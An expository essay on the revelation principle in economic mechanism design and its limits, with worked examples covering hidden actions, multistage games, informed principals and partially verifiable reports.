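# When direct mechanisms are not optimal: limits of the revelation principle in principal-agent games with private types and hidden states

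## The revelation principle and the argument behind it, 1973 to 1979

The revelation principle is a theorem of mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies how to choose the rules of an auction, a contract or a vote. It concerns a designer who needs information that other people hold privately. She may use any method to get it, such as sealed bids, haggling or a questionnaire in several rounds. According to the theorem, she loses nothing by instead asking each person directly for his private information and setting the consequences of each answer so that he does best by telling the truth.

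The theorem matters because nobody can list and compare all the procedures a designer might use, but honest question-and-answer procedures are easy to describe with a handful of inequalities. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, describes the resulting method, which is to find the best procedure of this kind and then translate it into something that resembles a real institution.

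When the theorem's conditions don't hold, however, a designer can sometimes do strictly better with a richer procedure than by asking agents once to report their private information truthfully.

### A seller, a buyer and an item that may not work

A seller owns one item and faces one buyer. The seller is the principal, who designs the rules of communication and decision, and the buyer is the agent, who has private information. If the item works, it is worth either 3 or 1 to the buyer. Only he knows which, and this private knowledge is his type. The seller's prior, the probability she assigns to each type, is one half.

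The item may also be faulty, which makes it worth nothing to either type. Only the seller can have it tested, so its condition is a hidden state, meaning a fact that affects payoffs and that the agent does not know but the principal observes or can reveal. The buyer's action, taken at the end, is to buy or decline.

A mechanism is a set of rules for who sends which message, when, and what follows from each. A posted price and a week of offers and counter-offers are both mechanisms. In a direct mechanism, the principal asks the agent only for his type, then makes a decision or recommends an action. This definition doesn't require the agent to answer truthfully, so Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, thought it could be misleading to call direct mechanisms "preference revelation mechanisms". When reporting the true type is a best choice for every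 type, economists call the mechanism incentive compatible (IC), a term from Leonid Hurwicz.

To predict what people will do under given rules, theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only his own strategy. If the players are unsure of one another's types, each maximises his expected payoff given his beliefs about those types, and the result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. With a single agent, each type simply picks the message that is best for him.

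The last requirement is commitment, the principal's ability to bind herself to the rules she announces. Without it, a buyer who admits that the item is worth 3 to him has to worry that the seller will abandon her prices and ask for 2.99.

### Signals and posterior beliefs

The seller may want to tell the buyer something about the item's condition. A signalling scheme is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each signal in each hidden state. Suppose half of all items work, and the seller commits to a lenient test. A working item always gets the signal "pass", while a faulty one gets "pass" with probability 1/4 and "fail" otherwise.

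A buyer who sees "pass" revises his belief by Bayes' rule. He divides the probability of a working item that passes by the probability of any item that passes:

P(works | "pass") = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

This 0.8 is the buyer's posterior belief after "pass", and his posterior after "fail" is 0. "Pass" comes up with probability 0.625, so the average posterior is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.5, which is the prior. The seller can spread the buyer's posteriors apart, but their average equals the prior under every signalling scheme.

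Even so, spreading them can be worth money. At a price of 1.8 and with no signal, a type-3 buyer expects the item to be worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and declines. After "pass" he expects 2.4 and buys. (A type-1 buyer declines either way.)

The theorems of the 1970s deal only with what the agents know, so for the rest of the argument we assume that the item works and everybody knows it.

### The principle and its discoverers

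By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism with a truthful equilibrium that produces the same outcome for every combination of types. The principal's payoff is therefore also the same, so her best payoff over all mechanisms equals her best payoff over incentive-compatible direct mechanisms.

The Academy credits the first version of the revelation principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that every significant voting system in which chance plays no role sometimes rewards a voter for misstating his preferences. He derived this from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. Players in a game form can send any kind of message, and a voting scheme is the special case in which the messages are professed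 preferences. Gibbard connected the two by turning arbitrary messages into reports of preferences. This step is the revelation principle for dominant strategies, which are strategies that are best for a player whatever the others do.

Several people extended the principle to Bayesian equilibrium at about the same time. In his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) lists Bengt Holmström's 1977 thesis, Robert Rosenthal's 1978 paper, 1979 papers by himself and by Dasgupta and colleagues, and a 1981 paper by Milton Harris and Robert Townsend. He describes all of these as independent discoveries that built on Gibbard and on Robert Aumann's 1974 work. Publication dates are a poor guide to priority here, since Myerson (1977) circulated his version as a discussion paper, *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, two years before the journal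 printed it. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had published a special case of the dominant-strategy version in 1977, as Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge in a note. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, recalls only that "a number of us" found the principle "more or less independently during the 1970s". Myerson extended the principle in 1982 to agents who also take hidden actions.

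### The simulation argument

Suppose the seller does not ask the buyer for his value. She lets him send one of two messages instead. "Firm" means that he buys the item for 1.8. "Soft" means that she tosses a coin, and he gets to buy at a price of 1 if it lands heads. He can also stay away and get 0. The expected payoffs are:

| Buyer's value | "firm" | "soft" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 | 1/2 × (3 − 1) = 1 |
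| 1 | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

The type-3 buyer sends "firm". The type-1 buyer is equally well off sending "soft" or staying away, so he sends "soft", by the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The seller expects 1/2 × 1.8 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1.15.

Now the seller drops the two messages and asks the buyer, "Is the item worth 3 or 1 to you?" She promises to treat "3" as if he had said "firm" and sell at 1.8, and to treat "1" as if he had said "soft" and toss the coin.

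Neither type of buyer gains by lying. A type-3 buyer who answers "1" gets the treatment for "soft", which is worth 1 to him, and he has already chosen 1.2 over 1. A type-1 buyer who answers "3" gets the treatment for "firm" and loses 0.8. The prices, the probabilities and the seller's 1.15 are unchanged.

The general proof works the same way. Let g(m) be the outcome that follows message m, and let s(t) be the message that type t sends in equilibrium. Because s(t) is a best choice, type t likes g(s(t)) at least as much as g(m) for every message m. Define the direct mechanism h by h(t) = g(s(t)). If type t reports some other type t′, he gets g(s(t′)), which he could have obtained in the original mechanism by sending s(t′). So he likes h(t) at least as much as h(t′), which is the definition of incentive compatibility. The direct mechanism gives the agent no new options, and it may remove some,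 since it drops the messages that no type sent.

The agent reports his type on the understanding that the principal has committed to play the agent's own strategy for him. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare identify this commitment as the key to the principle. The same notes account for the agent's decision whether to participate by adding "I do not wish to play" to the messages he can send.

The seller can use the direct version to find her best mechanism. She is currently undercharging the type-3 buyer, who strictly prefers telling the truth (1.2 against 1). She could raise his price to 2 before he became tempted to answer "1", which would increase her expected revenue to 1.25. She can earn more by making the answer "1" less attractive. Let q be the chance that a buyer who answers "1" gets to buy at 1. A type-3 buyer could then earn 2q by lying, so the most she can charge him is 3 − 2q,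 and her expected revenue is 1/2 × (3 − 2q) + 1/2 × q = 1.5 − 0.5q. The best q is zero, so she should sell only at a price of 3, for an expected revenue of 1.5. No direct mechanism gives her more, and by the revelation principle no other procedure does either.

### When the original mechanism rewards lying

The same construction works when agents lie to the original mechanism. Myerson gives an example in which a mediator helps two agents, a seller and a buyer, trade an item. The item is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, and each trader's two values are equally likely, independently of the other's. The mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends a trade at the price halfway between the two reports.

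This is a direct mechanism, and it looks fair, but it is not incentive compatible. Against an honest buyer, a seller with value $0 expects 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × $50 = $30 if he tells the truth. If he claims $80, he sells at $90 half the time and expects $45.

In one equilibrium of this game, the seller claims $80 whatever his true value is, and the buyer is honest. A buyer with value $100 then pays $90 and gains $10, whereas he would get nothing by claiming $20. To simulate this equilibrium, the mediator collects both reports, replaces the seller's with "$80", and applies the original rule. In Myerson's words, "nobody can gain by lying to himself", and the seller now has no reason to lie because the mediator exaggerates for him.

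The outcome is no better than before. Trade still happens only half the time, although both sides could gain from it in three cases out of four. The principle doesn't reduce the loss caused by private information, but it does allow one to calculate how much of that loss is unavoidable. Among plans that treat the two traders alike, Myerson finds that the probability of trade is highest under the following rule. When the values are $0 and $100, they trade at $50. When only one trader is eager (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), they trade with probability 5/6, at $20 if the eager one is the seller and at $80 if he is the buyer. An eager trader expects $33.33 whether he is honest or lies, so the constraint holds with equality. A worthwhile trade still fails to happen with probability 1/12, and no bargaining procedure that treats the traders alike can lower that probability.

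A mechanism includes what each agent knows when reporting. In this example, honesty is an equilibrium only because the traders report separately. If a seller with value $0 first heard the buyer report $100, he would claim $80 and expect 5/6 × 80 = $66.67 instead of $50.

With several agents, the proof also requires an assumption about beliefs. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the planner and all the agents know the probabilities that each agent assigns to the others' types. They suggest that the planner might provide this knowledge by publishing past frequencies. The beliefs must be about types. If an agent starts from beliefs about the messages that others will send, these change with every new set of messages, and Dasgupta and colleagues point out that it may then be impossible to reduce the mechanism to a direct one.

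### Two claims inside one theorem

The seller could also have run her "firm" and "soft" sale over two days. On Monday she offers the item at 1.8. If the buyer declines, she tosses a coin on Tuesday and, on heads, offers it at 1. If delay does not matter, a type-3 buyer buys on Monday, because the gain is 1.2 and the expected gain from waiting is only 1. A type-1 buyer waits. The outcomes are the same as in the two-message mechanism, so the same direct mechanism reproduces them.

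In this case the simulation argument replaces the buyer's behaviour with a true statement of his type and, separately, reduces two days of dealing to one question and one response. The truthful-report property is the claim that the principal can restrict attention to mechanisms with truthful type reports without lowering her best payoff. The one-round property is the claim that one report followed by one response from the principal is enough to reach that payoff.

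In the classical setting, the principal needs only one round of reports and loses nothing by making them honest. People often run these two claims together, but neither implies the other. A principal might get honest answers throughout but need two rounds of them, because she does best by asking something, revealing part of what she knows about a hidden state, and then asking again. Another might need only one round but do best with rules that lead some types to misreport, so that making everyone honest would cost her money.

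### What the argument assumes

The proof is only a few lines long because the setting supplies a great deal:

- Every type can send every report, true or false, at no cost.
- A report does not limit what the agent does later, so a buyer who has answered "1" may go on to act in any way open to a buyer who values the item at 3.
- The principal keeps her word, even when the report makes her wish that she had announced different rules.
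- There is one principal, and the agent is not dealing at the same time with a rival who has a mechanism of her own.
- An agent who has agreed to take part stays to the end, whatever he learns on the way.
- If the mechanism has several equilibria, the agents play the one that the principal prefers.
- The principal knows the prior, that is, how likely each type is.

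## Hidden actions and several stages, from 1982

In many dealings, the agent knows something the principal doesn't and then does something she cannot see. For example, a driver who buys insurance knows how dangerous his commute is, and then decides how carefully to drive. Economists call the problem of private information adverse selection and the problem of unobserved actions moral hazard. In *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, Myerson (1982) extended the revelation principle to settings with both problems.

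Each agent in this model has one of finitely many types and chooses one of finitely many private actions. The principal makes a decision, such as a payment, and can commit to it. She can also communicate with the agents at no cost, in as many rounds as she likes. In a direct mechanism, each agent secretly reports his type, and the principal then makes her decision and privately recommends an action to each agent. A direct mechanism is now incentive compatible if every type of every agent does best by reporting his type truthfully (honesty) and taking the recommended action (obedience), provided that the other agents do the same.

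The simulation argument needs one more step than before. After sending the agent's old messages for him, the principal also works out what replies the agent would have received and what action he would then have taken, and tells him to take that action. If the agent could gain by disobeying, with or without lying about his type, he could have gained in the same way in the old mechanism. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) point out in *Interacting mechanisms* that Myerson stated the result only for the principal's best payoff, but his proof also shows that the outcomes agents can reach in a Nash equilibrium of any mechanism are exactly those that incentive-compatible direct mechanisms produce.

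### Lying and disobeying together

It is tempting to check honesty and obedience one at a time, but this isn't enough. Suppose a client hires a builder for a job that is either easy or hard. Only the builder knows which, and the client cannot see how long he works. An easy job takes one week and a hard one four. Each week costs the builder 1, and he loses 5 if he leaves the job unfinished. The client offers a fee of 2 and recommends one week if he reports "easy", and offers a fee of 4 and recommends four weeks if he reports "hard". His payoffs are:

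| What the builder does | Job is easy | Job is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "easy", works one week | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Reports "easy", works four weeks | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Reports "hard", works four weeks | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Reports "hard", works one week | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 − 5 = −2 |

A builder with an easy job gets 1 if he is honest and obedient, 0 if he lies and then obeys, and −2 if he tells the truth and then disobeys. But if he lies and disobeys, he gets 3, because he collects the high fee for one week's work. To rule this out, the client has to pay at least as much for an easy job as for a hard one. Since a builder with a hard job won't accept less than 4, she pays 4 for both.

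The general constraint therefore covers every combination of a false report and a later deviation. For a single agent, let f(t) be the probability of type t, and let π(d, a | t) be the probability that the principal makes decision d and recommends action a after the report t. Let U be her payoff and V the agent's. A plan δ is a rule that names, for each recommendation a, the action δ(a) that the agent actually takes. The principal's problem is to choose the probabilities π so as to

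maximise Σ_t f(t) Σ_{d,a} π(d, a | t) U(d, a, t)

subject to, for all types t and t′ and all plans δ,

Σ_{d,a} π(d, a | t) V(d, a, t) ≥ Σ_{d,a} π(d, a | t′) V(d, δ(a), t).

The left side is what type t gets from reporting honestly and obeying, and the right side is what he gets from reporting t′ and then following δ. With two types and two actions there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 such inequalities, two of which only compare honest obedience with itself. If the agent can refuse to take part, the principal adds one more inequality per type. The objective and the constraints are linear in π, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve routinely.

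### Telling the agent only what to do

The agent in this program hears only a recommendation, not the principal's decision or her reasons. If she attached some further fact to each recommendation, the agent would have to be willing to obey given every possible fact. An agent who hears only "do a" has to be willing to obey on average over the facts that could lie behind it. This is a weaker condition, because an agent who is willing in every case is also willing on average. Withholding the further facts therefore never makes the principal worse off, and it can make her much better off.

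Suppose careful work costs the builder 1, and he loses 4 if an inspector comes and finds careless work. The client sends the inspector with probability 1/4 and always recommends care. Carelessness would cost the builder 1/4 × 4 = 1 on average, the same as careful work, so he may as well follow the recommendation, and he does careful work on every job. If the client told him in advance whether the inspector was coming, he would be careful only on the quarter of jobs that were inspected. She would then have to send the inspector to every job to get careful work on all of them.

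When there are several agents, each should hear only his own recommendation. Suppose two shopkeepers each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 6 if both prices are high and 0 if both are low. If only one price is low, that shopkeeper earns 7 and the other earns 2. An adviser picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both high, only the first low, or only the second low. She tells each shopkeeper only his own part. A shopkeeper who hears "high" thinks his rival is equally likely to charge a high or a low price, so he expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from disobeying. A shopkeeper who hears "low" knows that his rival's price is high, so he earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5 before hearing his recommendation. If the adviser announced both recommendations publicly, each shopkeeper would cut his price whenever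 she recommended "both high". With only public announcements, the two cannot average more than 4⅔ each.

This example has no private types and no decision by the principal. In that special case, as Forges and colleagues explain, the obedience constraints describe the correlated equilibria that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. If the agents have private types, the same reasoning gives the game's communication equilibria. Myerson's paper also covers games with several principals, each coordinating their own agents.

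### Infinitely many possible decisions

Myerson's linear program needs a finite list of decisions, but a payment or a probability can take infinitely many values. In *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2024, first circulated in 2022), Gan, Han and colleagues let the principal choose from any closed convex set, meaning one that includes its boundary and every average of its members. They assume that the agent's payoff is linear in the principal's decision (up to a constant) and that the principal's payoff is concave in it, so she never prefers a gamble between two decisions to their average. In their constraint, the agent sees her decision before he acts, so he can deviate differently after each decision.

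The principal may also face restrictions on the average of her decisions. In persuasion problems, for instance, her "decision" is the posterior belief she induces in the agent, and the average posterior must equal the prior.

Gan and colleagues prove a "succinct" revelation principle for this setting, which states that some optimal mechanism is truthful and direct and attaches only one decision to each pair of a reported type and a recommended action. This holds because the principal can replace several decisions attached to the same pair with their average. Suppose a builder who reports a certain type is told to work and learns whether his bonus for finishing is 0 or 10, which are equally likely. An honest builder of that type, for whom the work is effortless, expects 5. A liar for whom the work costs 4 would work only when the bonus is 10, so he expects 1/2 × (10 − 4) = 3. If the bonus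 is instead fixed at 5, the honest builder still gets 5, but the liar can no longer work only for the higher bonus and gets 1. Averaging doesn't change the reward for honesty and can't increase the reward for lying. It doesn't hurt the principal, because her payoff is concave, and it leaves the average decision unchanged, so any restriction on that average still holds. The argument fails for a finite list of decisions, since the average of two items on the list may not be on it.

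The result makes the problem small enough to compute, because the mechanism is now a table with one probability and one decision for each type and action. The constraints multiply the probability by the decision, which makes the problem harder to solve, so Gan and colleagues treat the product as a single variable and get a convex program. A computer can solve this program in time polynomial in the number of types, the number of actions and the dimension of the decision. If payments have no upper limit, an exact optimum may not exist. A payment of n made with probability 1/n is worth 1 on average however large n is, and the principal may keep gaining as n grows without ever reaching the best value. The algorithm then returns a mechanism that gives her a value as close to the best as she wishes.

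All this assumes that the principal knows the payoffs and the prior. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, drop this assumption and let her deal with the same agent over T rounds, in which he may lie to mislead her about his preferences. Their algorithm delays its responses to his reports, which weakens his motive to lie. Her total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of T, so her average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

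### Information that arrives over time

An agent may also learn things over time. *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) and *An approach to communication equilibria* (Forges, 1986) extended the principle to games with several periods. In each period, every agent may observe something new, and then sends a report, receives a message and acts. A mediator, who stands for the principal's mechanism, handles all communication. In the direct version, each agent reports what he has just observed and what he did in the previous period, and the mediator recommends an action. The truthful-report property still holds, but one report is no longer enough, because an agent cannot report what he has not yet learned.

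Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, give an intuitive proof of Forges's result. They first give each agent a personal mediator that communicates with the central one. The agent tells his personal mediator everything he sees and does, and it sends the messages his strategy calls for and tells him how to act. He has no reason to deceive it, because he writes its instructions himself. The proof then merges the personal mediators with the central one and fixes their instructions at the equilibrium strategies. Each agent can no longer change the instructions, so he has fewer ways to deviate than before, and honesty and obedience remain optimal for him.

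A principal can earn more by contracting before the agent learns his type. The seller of a working item can earn at most 1.5 from a buyer who already knows whether his value is 3 or 1. If they instead meet on Monday and he learns his value on Friday, he expects a value of 2 on Monday, so she can sell him the item then for 2 without a refund. The Monday terms need only be acceptable on average over the two types, whereas on Friday she would have to offer terms that each type is willing to accept.

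### Why an early signal cannot help when reports are free

By the same averaging argument, when reports are free and non-binding, the principal never gains by revealing something about the hidden state, such as whether the item works, before she asks for the agent's type.

Let her send a signal s with probability p(s) and then ask for the agent's type. Once s is out, the rest is an ordinary mechanism for an agent with new beliefs, so by Myerson's 1982 result we can assume that he is honest and obedient from there on. Write W(t | s) for what type t then expects after signal s, and L(t, t′, δ | s) for what he would expect if he reported t′ and followed the plan δ. Honesty and obedience have to be best after every signal:

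W(t | s) ≥ L(t, t′, δ | s) for every s, t, t′ and δ.

Multiply each of these inequalities by p(s) and add them up over the signals:

Σ_s p(s) W(t | s) ≥ Σ_s p(s) L(t, t′, δ | s) for every t, t′ and δ.

This is the constraint for a principal who asks first, then draws s without showing it to the agent and carries on as before. Outcomes and payoffs are the same as in the original mechanism. Asking first never makes honest reporting harder to secure, because the agent can no longer choose a different lie for each signal. If the state is correlated with the agent's type, the sum works the same way, with each type using his own probabilities of the signals.

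It can be strictly easier, because a sum of inequalities can hold even when one of them fails. Suppose the item works with probability 1/2 and the seller asks the buyer for his value. If he answers "3", she recommends buying at 1.4, whatever the item's condition. If he answers "1", she recommends declining. A type-3 buyer who knows nothing about the condition expects 1/2 × 3 − 1.4 = 0.1, so he is honest and buys. If she had first told him the condition, he would have gained 1.6 from buying a working item but refused to pay 1.4 for a faulty one.

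The seller may still reveal something after the buyer has made his report. For example, she can recommend buying only when the item has passed her test. The recommendation is then the signal, and it comes too late for the buyer to adjust his report to it.

The proof assumes that the agent is honest after every signal, and this step relies on reports being free and non-binding. If a report restricted what the agent could do later, the principal might want a type to lie after one signal and tell the truth after another. A question asked in advance could not reproduce that pattern.

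### Threats that nobody would carry out

The multistage result of Forges concerns Nash equilibrium, which does not require agents' choices to be best for them in situations that never arise. A threat can therefore deter one agent even if the other would not want to carry it out. To exclude such threats, economists often use sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It requires each agent's behaviour to be best for him, given his beliefs, at every point of the game, including points that the equilibrium never reaches. Those beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if all the players made rare mistakes, called trembles, as the probability of trembles approaches zero.

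Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle can fail under this stricter requirement. Their example has two agents and a mediator who also acts:

1. The first agent chooses A, B or C.
2. He sees the result of a fair coin, n or p, and the mediator chooses A or B.
3. The second agent and the mediator see whether the choices in the first two periods differ. The second agent then decides whether to punish.

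The first agent gains 1 if his choice differs from the mediator's, loses 1 if he is punished, and loses 3 if he chose C. The second agent loses 1 if he punishes, unless the first agent chose C and the coin came up p.

The mediator wants both choices to match, half the time on A and half on B, with no punishment. This is simple in a Nash equilibrium. The mediator tells the first agent to choose A or B at random, makes the same choice himself, and recommends punishment if the two choices differ. The first agent could gain 1 by disobeying but would lose 1 to the punishment, so he obeys.

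But on seeing a mismatch, the second agent is willing to punish only if he is certain of the combination of C and p. With honest reports and obedience, he can't be certain. The mediator can never recommend C, even by mistake, because the first agent would not obey, so the first agent can choose C only by his own mistake. He would then report whatever made punishment least likely, and since his payoff doesn't depend on the coin, he would do this equally well after n and after p. A recommendation to punish therefore cannot be stronger evidence for p than for n, so the second agent assigns probability at most 1/2 to the combination of C and p and refuses to punish.

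Sugaya and Wolitzky repair this with an extra message, which they call a "free pass". With a tiny probability 1/k, the mediator sends it to the first agent in place of A or B, promising that punishment will almost certainly not follow, whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie. After a free pass he chooses C by mistake with probability 1/k, and if he reports C and p, the mediator breaks the promise with probability 1/k and recommends punishment. Including the coin, this whole chain has probability 1/2 × 1/k³. Ordinary disobedience, after a recommendation of A or B, is much rarer, with a probability of about 2/k⁴. With k = 100, the free pass is about 25 times as likely as ordinary disobedience to explain a mismatch and a call for punishment, and with k = 10,000 it is about 2,500 times as likely. In the limit the second agent is certain of C and p, so he is willing to punish and the threat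 works. In the equilibrium itself, the mediator never sends the free pass.

This may seem far-fetched, since the second agent's willingness to punish depends entirely on which of two vanishingly rare accidents is more likely. It also requires a mediator who can make mistakes, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's main results don't hold if he can't. An earlier paper, *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication*, rules out mistakes by the mediator and likewise finds that honest reports and recommendations are not always enough. Forges and colleagues give an example in which the problem arises with only a single round of reports and actions, for the related concept of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

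The failure matters little if one only wants to know the principal's best payoff. Myerson's 1986 paper defines codominated actions, roughly those an agent could not justify by any belief consistent with what he has seen, if he presumes that nobody will take such actions later. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that some communication system can achieve an outcome in sequential equilibrium exactly when honest and obedient agents can achieve it in a Nash equilibrium without codominated actions. One can therefore calculate the best payoff by deleting these actions from the game and solving the usual linear inequalities, although running the mechanism may require a richer set of messages.

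In several classes of games, even this caution is unnecessary. With a single agent, any unexpected situation follows from the agent's own deviation, so we can replace his behaviour there with whatever is best for him without affecting anyone else's incentives. The revelation principle also holds if the agents only report and never act, which covers much of the work on dynamic mechanism design. It holds in games of pure moral hazard, where the agents take hidden actions but learn nothing that bears on later payoffs, and in models of social learning where each agent acts once and cares only about the state and his own action. Researchers had often cited Myerson's 1986 paper and considered only direct mechanisms, without quite claiming that this was harmless. Sugaya and Wolitzky justify the restriction for these classes. *Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) extends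 the multistage analysis to a designer who chooses what the players learn.

### A principal who already knows the state

So far the principal has chosen her rules before learning anything about the state. If she already knows the state, her choice of rules may reveal it. Suppose the seller has tested her item and can prove a good result. If the item works, she can show the proof, charge 3 and expect to earn 1.5. If she conceals the result in every case and charges 1.5, a type-3 buyer is just willing to buy, and she expects to earn 0.75 whether the item works or not. Before the test, each policy is worth 0.75 to her. After it, a seller with a working item prefers to show the proof. A buyer who is asked for 1.5 without proof will therefore conclude that the item is faulty and decline.

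Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, describes a principal who can conceal her information only by proposing the same mechanism whatever she knows, even though what she knows affects which mechanism she prefers. His answer starts from the inscrutability principle, that she loses nothing by making a proposal that reveals nothing. Suppose she would propose a different mechanism in each state. She can instead propose a single mechanism that combines them, in which she confidentially reports the state and that state's rules apply. She reports truthfully because in each state she preferred that state's rules to the others. The agents' constraints held after each separate proposal, so adding them up shows that they also hold on average, as with early signals.

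The principle doesn't determine which inscrutable mechanism she should choose, because she may prefer different ones in different states. Myerson proposes a set of reasonable compromises, the "neutral optima", and proves that at least one always exists. In some settings no compromise is necessary. Mylovanov and Tröger, in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, show that a principal who has private information can still implement the contract that was best for her before she learned it, if money can change hands and each party's information is independent of the others' and affects only that party's payoff. This result doesn't cover the seller with the tested item, because what she knows affects the item's value to the buyer.

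## Reports that are impossible, costly or limited in length, from 1986

The simulation argument assumes that type t could have sent whatever message type t′ sent in the original mechanism. If he couldn't, the direct mechanism gives him an option he never had.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied an agent whose true type determines which reports he can make. Economists call this partial verification, because a report that only some types can make proves that the agent is one of them. For example, if an auditor accepts errors of up to 10%, a firm with a profit of 100 can report 110 but not 121.

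### Three types and two outcomes

The agent is type 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The principal chooses outcome a or b, and every type prefers b. She earns 1 if she chooses the outcome she wants for the agent's true type and 0 otherwise.

| True type | Reports he can make | Outcome she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | a |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | b |
| 3 | 3 | b |

The principal can guarantee herself the maximum payoff of 1 by choosing b after the report "3" and a after "1" or "2". Type 1 cannot report 3, so he gets a. Types 2 and 3 both report 3 and get b, so the result depends on type 2 lying.

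Now require honesty. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of b after each report. Type 1 can report 2, so he is honest only if p₁ ≥ p₂. (Type 2 also needs p₂ ≥ p₃, but the bound doesn't use this.) The principal expects

1/3 × [(1 − p₁) + p₂ + p₃].

Since p₂ is at most p₁, the first two terms add up to at most 1, and p₃ is at most 1, so she earns at most 2/3. She can earn that by always choosing b. Requiring truthful reports therefore lowers her payoff by a third, so the truthful-report property fails, but the one-round property still holds. Green and Laffont used the same three sets of reports in their counterexample, which Strausz restates in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (2017).

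### The nested range condition

Write M(t) for the set of reports that type t can make, which always includes the true one. Green and Laffont's nested range condition is that

if t′ is in M(t), then M(t′) is contained in M(t).

The condition means that an agent who can pass himself off as t′ can also make every report that t′ can make. The example violates it, because type 1 can report 2 and type 2 can report 3, but type 1 cannot report 3. The principal used this restriction to give b to type 2 but not to type 1.

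If the condition holds, the old proof still works. An agent who can report t′ in the direct mechanism could also have sent the message that t′ sent in the original mechanism, so lying gives him no outcome he couldn't already get there.

If the condition fails, some type t can report t′ but cannot make some report x that t′ can make. Suppose every type prefers b to a, and the principal chooses b after x and a after any other report. Then t′ gets b and t gets a. To get the same outcomes from truthful reports, the principal would have to choose b after the report t′, but then t would also report t′. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for the revelation principle to hold whatever the principal and agent prefer.

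The condition concerns only whether the principal loses anything by requiring honest reports, not how much the principal earns. One could satisfy it in the example by letting type 1 report 3 as well. Type 1 could then get whatever the other types get, and no mechanism, honest or not, would earn the principal more than 2/3. Taking away type 1's ability to report 2 would also satisfy the condition, and an honest mechanism would then earn the principal 1.

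Agents who can hide things but not invent them usually satisfy the condition. If customers can claim to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier, someone who came at noon can make every claim available to someone who came at one o'clock. The condition fails when agents can tell small lies but not large ones. With the lenient auditor, a firm at 100 can report 110 and a firm at 110 can report 121, but a firm at 100 cannot report 121. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, examined the condition's economic meaning and concluded that it may be too restrictive.

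When the revelation principle fails, the design problem also becomes computationally harder. The principal only has to check a list of inequalities if reports are honest, but otherwise she has to work out which type should tell which lie. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, notes that even deciding whether a given goal is attainable then becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

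*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, revised October 2026) applies the nested range condition to AI agents, which may hide a capability but cannot fake one they lack. Tian assumes that if one type can imitate another, it can also send every message available to that type, and proves that it is then enough to consider mechanisms in which agents report honestly and obey recommendations, even over many periods and with hidden actions. The mechanism may recommend only actions that the reported type can carry out and the principal has authorised.

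### Separating the claim from the proof

When type 2 reports "3" in the example, he misstates his type but also proves that he isn't type 1. The drawback of requiring honest reports is that it removes this proof along with the falsehood. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) separates statements from evidence. Agents can say anything, but can present only evidence that exists. For example, only someone who has found a rare coin can show it, though he can also choose to hide it.

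If the reports 1, 2 and 3 are treated as documents and the agent also states his type, the principal can choose b for anyone who presents document 3. Type 2 then truthfully states his type, presents document 3 and gets b. Type 1 can also claim to be type 2, but he doesn't have the document. The principal earns 1 and nobody lies. Bull and Watson prove more generally that if the agents submit their messages and evidence all at once, the principal can reach any achievable outcome with truthful statements of type, each accompanied by some piece of evidence.

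The principal still has to find the right evidence for each type, which can depend on her goal. In another of Bull and Watson's examples, type X has only document Q, type Z has only document R, and type Y can present either but not both. All three types prefer b. If the principal wants b for X and Y but not for Z, Y must present Q, since Z could copy him if he presented R. If she wants b for Y and Z but not for X, Y must present R.

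For this reason, Kephart considers the restored principle of little use to a designer searching for a mechanism. Strausz regards the classical principle as fully restored if the evidence is counted as part of the outcome, because incentive constraints then describe everything that is attainable. These judgements are compatible because the constraints are easy to check once each type has been assigned a document, but with ten types and three documents there can be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 assignments to check.

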